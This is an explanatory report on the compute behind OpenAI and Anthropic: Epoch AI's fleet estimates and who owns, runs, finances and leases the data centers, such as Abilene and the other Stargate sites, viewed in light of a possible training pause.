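# Who controls the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic train on

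## The computing power behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and how it is counted

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Training and running such models takes an enormous amount of computing capacity, or "compute", and both companies rent nearly all of theirs from other firms, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX. This complicates a training pause, meaning a decision or an order to stop some or all training of new frontier models (the most capable models of their day) while existing products keep running. If either lab paused, the chips would still be in buildings owned by other companies. The lab might use them for other work, the owner might give them to its own AI team or rent them to another customer, or they might sit idle while the lab kept paying.

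Neither lab publishes a count of its chips, so outsiders estimate the number from electricity and financial data, and from leaks. The fullest public attempt is *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI.

### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training or running a model. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. A single chip is far too slow for a frontier model, so engineers connect thousands of them into a cluster that can work on one job. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100s to train Llama 3 405B, in one of the largest known training runs of 2024. A data center is the building or campus that houses the clusters, along with their power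 supply and cooling. Large data centers hold far more chips than one training run requires. Colossus 1, SpaceX's site near Memphis, Tennessee, has about 230,000 Nvidia chips.

Labs use these chips for R&D, which includes experiments and training new models, and for inference, which means running finished models to answer users. A training pause affects only R&D, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The division between the two is not always strict. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

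### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies usually describe the size of a computing fleet by the electricity it can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough for roughly 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion.

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so two fleets that draw the same number of gigawatts can differ a lot in what they can train. A second unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), measures computing speed relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. Another chip's H100e value is its own peak 8-bit speed divided by that figure. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as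 about 2.3 million H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 comes out at about two thirds. The conversion uses theoretical peak speeds, and Epoch AI warns that a chip's actual usefulness depends on the job.

OpenAI has disclosed computing capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures to H100 equivalents (H100e) using the power each chip draws, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A gigawatt therefore supports about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1.2 million if they are GB200s. OpenAI has both, plus some older chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling around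 that time, and that older chips stayed in use because OpenAI mostly rents on contracts of several years. With that mix, 1.9 GW gives about 1.74 million H100e, or a little over 900,000 per gigawatt. Because newer chips provide more computing per watt, OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while its power roughly tripled.

OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on equipment only. If the figure covers the whole facility, this estimate could fall to just over a million H100e. A separate calculation gives nearly the same result as the higher figure, which is a decent reason to favor it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and dividing that spending (adjusted for growth during the year) by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e.

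All of this concerns machines that are already running, while headlines about gigawatts often refer to contracts. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States, more than five times the capacity it had running four months earlier. A pause would raise questions about both kinds of capacity, but only working chips could be used to train someone else's model the following week.

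### Five labs at the end of 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five labs it believes have the most compute. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are part of much larger companies. A third is SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Lab | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
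| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power figure in a leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's statements about its Colossus sites |

Epoch AI calculates the intervals by simulation, giving each uncertain input a range, drawing from those ranges many times and reporting the middle 90% of the results. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because they depend mainly on a guess at how much of the parent company's fleet each lab gets, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The SpaceXAI figure is the least uncertain, although Epoch AI gives it as 635,000 in its documentation and 615,000 in the launch post.

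Anthropic's figure deserves more caution than its interval suggests, because it is based on a competitor's estimate. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI argued that compute gave it a structural lead and put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW, against 1.9 GW for itself (Quartz, 2026). That argument gave OpenAI a reason to guess low. Epoch AI allows for this by letting the true value range from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It then lowers its estimate of the fleet's computing power somewhat, since about half of Anthropic's power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than the rest.

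Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet according to the memo it had nearly three quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper, or that the two spending figures may cover different things. Epoch AI also estimates that the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 there and at a second Amazon site in Mississippi, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rents elsewhere. These estimates make a total of around a million H100e or more quite believable, but the exact ratio between the two labs is much less certain.

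Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own cloud services, on their own machines. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude this way, so its total includes them, and they make up roughly 10% of it. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to serve GPT models, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures probably leave them out. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. For the purpose of a pause, the count without these chips is probably better, because a lab may be unable to move them to other work.

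The estimates measure the chips a lab can use, whether or not it is using them, so a lab's estimate would not change if it stopped training but kept its clusters.

### What has changed since

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still listed its September edition as the latest source of lab-by-lab estimates. The fleets have certainly grown since then, and spending is the best recent indicator. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

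At $1.30 to $2 per hour for one H100e, about the range of prices in Epoch AI's models for 2025, $40 billion a year would rent roughly 2.3 to 3.5 million H100e, or two to three times Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. This estimate is probably high, because rental prices rose in 2026 and some infrastructure spending goes to things other than chip time.

Forecasts in gigawatts differ more. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI's memo projected 3 to 4 GW for Anthropic by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites other forecasters who expected 5 to 6 GW for each lab. Anthropic's S-1 could have resolved the difference, but Tom's Hardware found no gigawatt figures in it. The end-2025 figures are still the only ones that are comparable across all five labs. They understate how much capacity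 a pause would involve today, very likely by a factor of two or more.

### Large users who own very little

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of this hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center fleets. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, nearly three times what OpenAI was renting from all its suppliers.

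The two labs are large users of AI compute but well short of dominant. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they accounted for 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The number of working chips is uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but a chip can spend months in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. About 16 million were running if the typical delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. The September medians for the two labs add up to 18% of the first total and 24% of the second, so their true share could be a little above Epoch AI's range. It is also likely to be rising, since both labs have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

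Others already control most AI compute, so a pause at one lab would not come close to stopping AI development by itself. But the capacity involved is huge compared with what any single rival has. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have been more than everything SpaceXAI was using. That much spare capacity is hard to find elsewhere because much of the remaining compute is already committed under long contracts.

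### The argument to be tested

This leads to the worry that if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped training, a competitor would take over its compute and continue frontier training. For that to happen, four things have to be true of the same machines. Each may well be true of some of a lab's clusters but not others.

1. The pause leaves machines without work. If it doesn't, the lab moves them to something else, most obviously to serving customers, and nothing comes free. Anthropic has told investors that demand for its products exceeds the compute it has, as Tom's Hardware reports.
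2. The lab gives up its claim to them. A lab that expects to resume training may prefer to hold on to clusters it would struggle to get back. In that case they stand idle, paid for and ready for the restart.
3. The contract lets the owner reuse them. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave those deals only if the supplier commits a serious breach. Where a contract keeps the machines reserved for a tenant with no use for them, they sit unused until it expires or the two sides agree on new terms.
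4. Someone able to train frontier models takes them, whether that is the owner's own AI team or another lab. Capacity has moved between rivals before: since May 2026 SpaceX, which has a frontier lab of its own, has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If no such taker appears, the machines go to customers with more ordinary needs, or the owner is left with idle chips and no rent.

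## Owning, running and renting a cluster

Whether a paused lab's machines could end up training a competitor's model depends on who may decide what they do, and that is often not the owner. Seven companies have some hold on the data center in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's name for its large data center projects. OpenAI uses the chips there, but a second company owns them and a third owns the land.

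### Seven kinds of control

A tenant is a company with a contractual right to use a building or a cluster it does not own. Contracts differ, but when a tenant stops work the usual position is roughly this:

| Kind of control | What it covers | What its holder can do when the tenant stops work |
|---|---|---|
| Title to land and building | The site, the shell and usually the cooling and power equipment | Keep collecting rent, and look for a new tenant once the lease ends |
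| Title to the chips | The servers and often the network between them | Sell them or rent them out, if no contract reserves them for the tenant |
| Daily operation | Keeping the machines running and giving users access | Physically admit another user, with or without the right to do so |
| Right to use | Choosing which jobs run on the machines | Switch them to other work or leave them idle |
| Right to design | Choosing the chips, network, racks and cooling before construction | Very little, because the choices are already in place |
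| Right to hand over | Subletting, transferring a lease or re-letting (renting to a new customer) | Bring in a new user, often only with someone else's consent |
| Lender's claim | Security over the building, the rent or the chips | Nothing while the borrower keeps to the loan; after a default, take over the asset or force a sale |

During a lease, the tenant uses property that someone else owns. The owner of a rented building can sell it, but the buyer normally takes on the lease. The company that runs the cluster could technically give another customer access to the chips within hours, though its contract with the tenant may forbid it.

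A lab that stops training but keeps making its payments does not seem to give any lender a reason to step in. Lenders become important if the pause leads to missed payments.

The right to transfer the machines matters most to a competitor that wants them, and more than one company can hold part of that right. The tenant may be able to sublet, and the owner may be able to re-let after the tenant gives up its claim. If each needs the other's consent, a quick transfer requires the two to agree.

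### Abilene, layer by layer

Lancium, a company that develops sites with large power connections, owns the land. DCOA, the local development corporation, helped it expand into Abilene in 2021 (DCOA, 2025). By March 2025 Lancium had built a 200-megawatt substation on its campus and was building a one-gigawatt substation. It leases about 90 acres to Crusoe, a data center developer (Texas Economic Development Council, 2024), so the land and the buildings have different owners.

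Crusoe (2024) initially announced it would own the data center itself. In October 2024 it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, a provider of capital to data center owners. The venture began with $3.4 billion for 206 megawatts, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). In May 2025 the partners added $11.6 billion, bringing the total to $15 billion for eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts. Construction began on the first two buildings in June 2024 and on the other six in March 2025, according to Crusoe (2025).

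Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash, and most of the rest was debt. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase. For the second, it led a group of lenders that provided $7.1 billion, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The two loans total $9.4 billion, slightly less than the $9.6 billion in a Financial Times report that Siegler quotes in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*. Pulse 2.0's *Lancium* reports that Lancium has borrowed $600 million to develop its campus, so a separate set of lenders probably has a claim on the land.

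The joint venture rents the whole campus to a single tenant. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) identifies the tenant only as a Fortune 100 hyperscaler, but press reports name Oracle and describe a 15-year lease. Oracle also took on the purchase of about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for roughly $40 billion, more than two and a half times the cost of the campus. It has by far the most money at stake on the site, although it owns no part of the buildings.

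OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. With all eight buildings running, the site would provide about a million H100e, well over half of all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated in April that four buildings were running and together provided about half a million H100e, and projected that the campus would be complete in the third quarter of 2026. By April, OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand further and Microsoft had taken over the project next door, as WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports.

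Sources differ on who runs the site from day to day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secured $11.6 billion for a massive data center* names Crusoe as the operator, while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) describes Oracle as operating the buildings as part of its cloud. Most likely both are right, and Crusoe looks after the buildings while Oracle runs the servers inside them. A failure on either side can stop the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and put several buildings out of action for days.

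If OpenAI stopped training at Abilene, OpenAI and Oracle would in practice decide what happened to the machines. OpenAI could use them to serve ChatGPT, since the site already runs both training and inference. If OpenAI left them idle, Oracle would have the technical means to give them to another cloud customer, but its contract with OpenAI would determine whether it had the right. Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure would still collect rent from Oracle, with no obvious say in how the chips were used. JPMorgan would have no grounds to act. Even in a default, its claim would probably cover the buildings and the rent but not Oracle's chips, because its loans paid for buildings.

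### Why Oracle signed the lease

OpenAI had hoped for a much larger role. In 2025 its employees toured the country looking for sites of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. The plan failed because of borrowing costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI found it would have to pay a significant premium to borrow on its own, while lenders offered considerably better terms if a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease.

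A developer borrows most of the construction cost before it collects any rent, and the bank expects the tenant's rent to repay the loan, so the bank has to judge whether the tenant will still be paying many years from now. At Abilene, $9.4 billion of the $15 billion was debt, and the lease runs for 15 years, longer than OpenAI had existed when the partners closed the financing. If the tenant fails, the bank's security is a specialized building that needs another customer with a use for hundreds of megawatts. Banks therefore charge more interest or lend less when the tenant is riskier. On the Abilene debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $94 million a year.

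Because Oracle is the tenant, the lenders are much less exposed to OpenAI. Oracle would ordinarily owe the rent even if OpenAI stopped paying for the computing power. Tom's Hardware does put the debt behind Oracle's Stargate commitments at more than $100 billion and describes the company's free cash flow as negative. But Oracle has a long-established business and many other customers, and the lenders only needed it to be less risky than OpenAI.

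Oracle took the lease at Abilene, bought the chips, and runs them in its own cloud for OpenAI to use. The two companies later agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity together and, reportedly, to share the risk of cost overruns.

Siegler points out that OpenAI also lacked $40 billion to spend on chips and a building to put them in. Abilene was already under construction and had lost its intended user when xAI (now SpaceXAI) walked away from a deal with Oracle. Even with cheap loans, OpenAI would have had trouble getting its own site running as quickly.

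The account of the lenders' preferences comes from unnamed sources, but a later deal supports it. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the site. This time Nvidia provided the stronger credit, with a guarantee of up to $105 billion. According to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026), it covers part of the lease and power payments and a minimum value for the site. SB Energy's chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said Nvidia's involvement would help secure "investment-grade financing", as quoted in Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*.

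Nvidia's obligations under the guarantee may end early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). That condition strongly suggests that OpenAI needed the guarantee because of its credit.

Nvidia got some control in return for its guarantee. It will be the exclusive chip supplier for the part of the site it is backing, which takes one of the main design choices away from OpenAI. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can assume the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant or start a sale. A training pause would not trigger these default rights as long as OpenAI kept paying.

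Selling a building would not necessarily free it for another tenant either. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that, under the signed guarantee for the first Ohio building, SB Energy may sell the building together with its lease and keep the right to any payments from Nvidia. OpenAI would remain the tenant under the new owner.

### Milam County: design without ownership

OpenAI has a larger role in Milam County, Texas, than an ordinary tenant. By June 2025, SB Energy was planning a $3 billion data center in the county and still needed a tenant, according to The Real Deal's *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* (2025). OpenAI hoped the site would be the first data center it built for itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan that September and October to negotiate with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son.

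OpenAI and SoftBank reached a compromise in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease and chosen SB Energy to build and operate the site. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI kept control of the design, which, according to Tom's Hardware, covers the racks, cooling, power infrastructure and cluster architecture (how many chips work together as one unit and how they connect).

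Tom's Hardware's further claim that OpenAI has design authority over every campus it occupies seems too strong, because Crusoe promoted its own design approach when it announced Abilene. Even at Milam, credit for the design is a little unclear. OpenAI's announcement credits both companies with designing the site to save water, while the version from SB Energy (2026) credits only SB Energy.

The right to design the building also matters much less once construction is finished. If OpenAI gave up the lease, it could not use that right to keep another tenant out, though its design choices might still affect who would want the space. A site laid out for very large training runs is probably worth more to another frontier lab than to a company that needs a few hundred chips, although an operator can divide a large cluster among smaller customers.

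It is unclear who will own the chips at Milam. Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own them, based on 2025 announcements that predate the January lease. SB Energy's prospectus, as reproduced by Renaissance Capital, describes income from leases and service agreements for data center capacity and from selling electricity. That sounds more like a landlord that provides the building and power while the tenant arranges its own chips. OpenAI may buy its own chips in Ohio, where Nvidia has discussed financing the purchase, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*.

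Who owns the chips at Milam would matter in a pause. If SoftBank owned them, OpenAI's position would be much the same as at Abilene. If OpenAI owned them and left, the landlord could offer a rival only an empty building, and the rival would need to bring its own chips or buy OpenAI's. In that case, a lender that had financed the chips might also have a claim on them, separate from the claims on the building.

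OpenAI's $500 million investment does little to change this. SoftBank has a majority of SB Energy, and OpenAI is likely to hold only a single-digit percentage of the shares after the company's planned stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. An investor of that size has no right to choose who rents a building. But OpenAI does have bargaining power. To get it as the anchor tenant at Milam, SB Energy gave it warrants, which are rights to acquire shares on set terms. SB Energy valued them at $3.6 billion in January 2026 and $5.5 billion at the end of June, and is treating them as a discount on OpenAI's rent, as w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* explains. OpenAI was such a valuable customer that it received warrants worth eleven times its investment, even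 though lenders considered it a weak credit.

SB Energy had no data centers in operation when it filed to go public, and it warned investors that its near-term revenue and project financing depended heavily on OpenAI's performance under the lease. Performance mostly means paying, so SB Energy and its lenders could tolerate an idle site if OpenAI kept paying full rent. SB Energy would be in a poor position to refuse if OpenAI wanted to sublet the site or change the terms. OpenAI also has reason to be careful, because its warrants would lose value if SB Energy got into trouble.

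Most of this concerns machines that are not yet installed. In April 2026, Epoch AI found steel framing and roofing on the first Milam building but no working capacity. It projected that the full 1.2 gigawatts would come online at the end of 2028. A pause before the chips arrive would put the lease in doubt, but it would not immediately give a competitor any computing capacity to train on.

### Models that cloud companies run for their own customers

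A lab has much less control over the machines that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models to their own cloud customers. Epoch AI notes that the lab may lack operational control over this capacity, so it may be unable to move the machines to research.

The cloud company owns the chips, operates them and takes the customers' orders. The lab has rights over the model. It could stop the machines from serving the model by withdrawing it altogether, but the cloud company would then decide what to run on them next.

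Paying for the machines does not necessarily give a lab control of them either. Anthropic pays for the machines behind these sales, counts all the revenue as its own and gives the cloud company a share. Epoch AI used that share to estimate that this capacity is roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. Anthropic reportedly passed $360 million to its cloud partners in 2025, and partners usually get about half the gross margin (what is left of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers). If the gross margin is between 40% and 80%, the partners' share would be 20 to 40% of revenue, which puts total sales at $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. The share of total compute is smaller because most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training.

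Anthropic may be unable to redirect the capacity it pays for. OpenAI, by contrast, does not pay for the machines Microsoft uses to host its models. Before 2026, OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from the models Microsoft hosted, and since the companies renegotiated in April 2026, it has received none.

Anthropic says it runs its compute as a single shared resource, which probably best describes the clusters it rents directly. During a training pause, the cloud companies would still be serving Claude and GPT to customers, so their machines would stay busy. Even if demand fell, the spare capacity would go back to Amazon, Google or Microsoft before either lab could use it for research.

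## Whose data centers OpenAI uses

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on chips that Oracle owns in Abilene, and Oracle will own most of the hardware at the other US sites under construction for OpenAI. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI for years before Oracle did, and it may well still provide more of OpenAI's day-to-day computing power. It is hard to say how much capacity a pause would leave with each supplier, because OpenAI's accounts are not public. The company submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and warned that a listing might be "a while" off, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. The available figures come from OpenAI's announcements, its suppliers' statements and press reports of varying quality.

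### From one supplier to many

Microsoft began backing OpenAI in 2019 and got an early commitment from it to move some of its services exclusively to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. In 2025 OpenAI also turned to CoreWeave, Google and Oracle because demand was so heavy. In 2026 it still told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", and that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure that had been in place for years, so the wording is poor evidence of how large Microsoft's share was then.

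In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank intended to give OpenAI its own data centers, beginning with 20. The partners argued for months about who would control the sites, which added to OpenAI's trouble with borrowing. By April 2026 OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the venture and was signing separate deals with Oracle and others, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI described Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

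The name "Stargate" now covers sites with different owners, lenders and contracts. No Stargate company could decide what happened to all the machines during a pause, and an agreement with Oracle about Abilene would not cover a SoftBank site.

Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusivity agreement in the same month. Tom's Hardware presented the change as opening the way to partnerships with Amazon and Google. OpenAI was already using three other clouds in 2025, so the change cannot have been what first allowed it to rent elsewhere. The remaining exclusivity probably had more to do with where OpenAI could sell its models. Microsoft has even gained a little business from OpenAI since then. It took over the lease on a site in Narvik, Norway, that OpenAI had planned to rent from the British developer Nscale, and OpenAI will rent computing power there from Microsoft instead.

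OpenAI's spending shows how little it owns. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and made just $46 million of capital expenditures in a quarter. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for a little over one megawatt of AI data center. Brockman expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute over the year, so it must be spending nearly all of that on using other companies' machines.

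OpenAI seems to want to own more again. In August 2026 its finance chief argued that direct control is worth having where OpenAI can integrate the parts more tightly (Friar, 2026, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*). She presented Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, which is for inference, and mentioned a data center project in Georgia called Camellia without saying who would own it. In November OpenAI made promises to local communities about "the campuses we own and operate" (quoted in Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*). The phrase may refer to planned sites. OpenAI's capital spending in the first half of the year was so low that it is unlikely to own a large training cluster yet.

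### What OpenAI has contracted for

Friar named Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank among OpenAI's suppliers, along with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. She did not give contract sizes. Many of the dollar figures below come from Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* (2025), which compiled company announcements, filings and permits up to November 2025.

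Oracle's contract has better and more recent support. It covers 4.5 GW on top of Abilene, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, gives the reported price as $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027. The information on the SB Energy sites comes from the parties themselves: SoftBank's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), for Milam County, and OpenAI (2026) for Pike County, Ohio.

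| Owner of the chips | Sites | Contracted size | Length | Running in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure data centers worldwide | $250 billion or more, as of 2025; no GW figure | Long-term | Yes, probably a large share of the total | Converge Digest, Mint |
| Oracle | Abilene and four other Stargate sites | 4.5 GW plus Abilene; reported $300 billion | Five years from 2027 | Abilene, nearly complete | CNA, ServerNews |
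| Amazon | AWS data centers worldwide | $38 billion; later reports say $138 billion, with about 2 GW of Trainium | Seven years for the first $38 billion | Yes, amount unknown | Converge Digest, later press reports |
| CoreWeave | United States and Europe | $22.4 billion over several deals | Varies by deal | Yes, amount unknown | Converge Digest |
| Google | Google Cloud | No figure | No figure | In use in 2025, unclear since | Mint |
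| Cerebras | No sites named | No figure in OpenAI's list | No figure | Listed as a supplier in August | Friar |
| SoftBank or OpenAI (undecided or undisclosed) | Milam County, Texas; Pike County, Ohio | 1.2 GW and about 8 GW | 20 years in Ohio | Probably nothing yet | Morrison Foerster, OpenAI |

OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft predates the April 2026 renegotiation, and it is unclear how much of it survived. The known changes concern exclusivity and revenue sharing, neither of which would cancel a promise to buy computing power. OpenAI is still a big Azure customer. In June 2026 Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* described Microsoft as OpenAI's largest cloud provider, and Friar described Microsoft's compute as foundational to OpenAI's growth. None of this shows that OpenAI still owes the full amount, so the figure is best treated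 as what the two companies had agreed in 2025.

Oracle's reported $300 billion contract, spread evenly over five years, comes to $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. For 4.5 GW, that is about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If capacity averaged roughly 1.25 GW, the midpoint, OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt. The similar prices suggest that the $300 billion and the 4.5 GW belong to the same deal, and that OpenAI would have the use of nearly all of that capacity for most of the five years. But most of the sites are not due for completion until the end of 2028, so either the early payments would have to be much smaller than $60 billion a year or the term would have to run later than reported.

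At the same price, Microsoft's $250 billion contract would rent a little under 4 GW for five years, which is comparable to Oracle's. Amazon's original $38 billion contract would rent about 0.4 GW for seven years, and CoreWeave's $22.4 billion about a third of a gigawatt for five. These conversions are rough, because prices differ between chips and a cloud commitment can also cover storage and ordinary servers. They still show that CoreWeave supplies OpenAI with much less capacity than Microsoft or Oracle does, though some of CoreWeave's capacity is for training.

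Amazon, which is also an investor in OpenAI, has a less clear role. The original contract was for clusters of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which suit large training runs. The larger reported total includes about 2 GW of Amazon's own Trainium chips, which OpenAI could use for training only if it adapted its software to them. A contract of that size would make Amazon OpenAI's third major data center provider, but it is unknown how much of the capacity was running by late 2026.

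Google's absence from OpenAI's August list could mean that their arrangement had ended or shrunk, or that Friar didn't name every provider. Cerebras makes unusually large chips best known for producing fast responses to users, so its machines probably matter little for training. Lambda, another neocloud, has listed OpenAI as a customer but hasn't disclosed the size of their arrangement.

### The seven Stargate sites

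Press reports often add up the gigawatts of sites at very different stages. A site counts as announced once the companies have named it or signed a lease. It is financed once someone has committed the money for the buildings and the chips, and that money may come from different lenders. Construction can start before all the money is in place, and a finished building still needs chips, power and testing before anyone can train a model in it.

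Epoch AI surveyed the seven US sites in April 2026, using satellite images and public documents. The table updates Epoch's findings where a later source exists. Power figures cover the whole facility, including cooling.

| Site | Developer | Hardware owner | Planned power (GW) | Planned compute (million H100e) | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 | 1.0 | Operating and nearly complete, November 2026 |
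| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 | 4.2 | Chip racks due within weeks, November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 | 5.1 | Under construction, September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank, under 2025 plans | 1.2 | 2.5 | Under construction, no revenue by September 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 | 2.6 | Foundation work, February 2026 |
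| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 | 2.9 | Foundation work, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank, under 2025 plans | under 0.3 | under 0.3 | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

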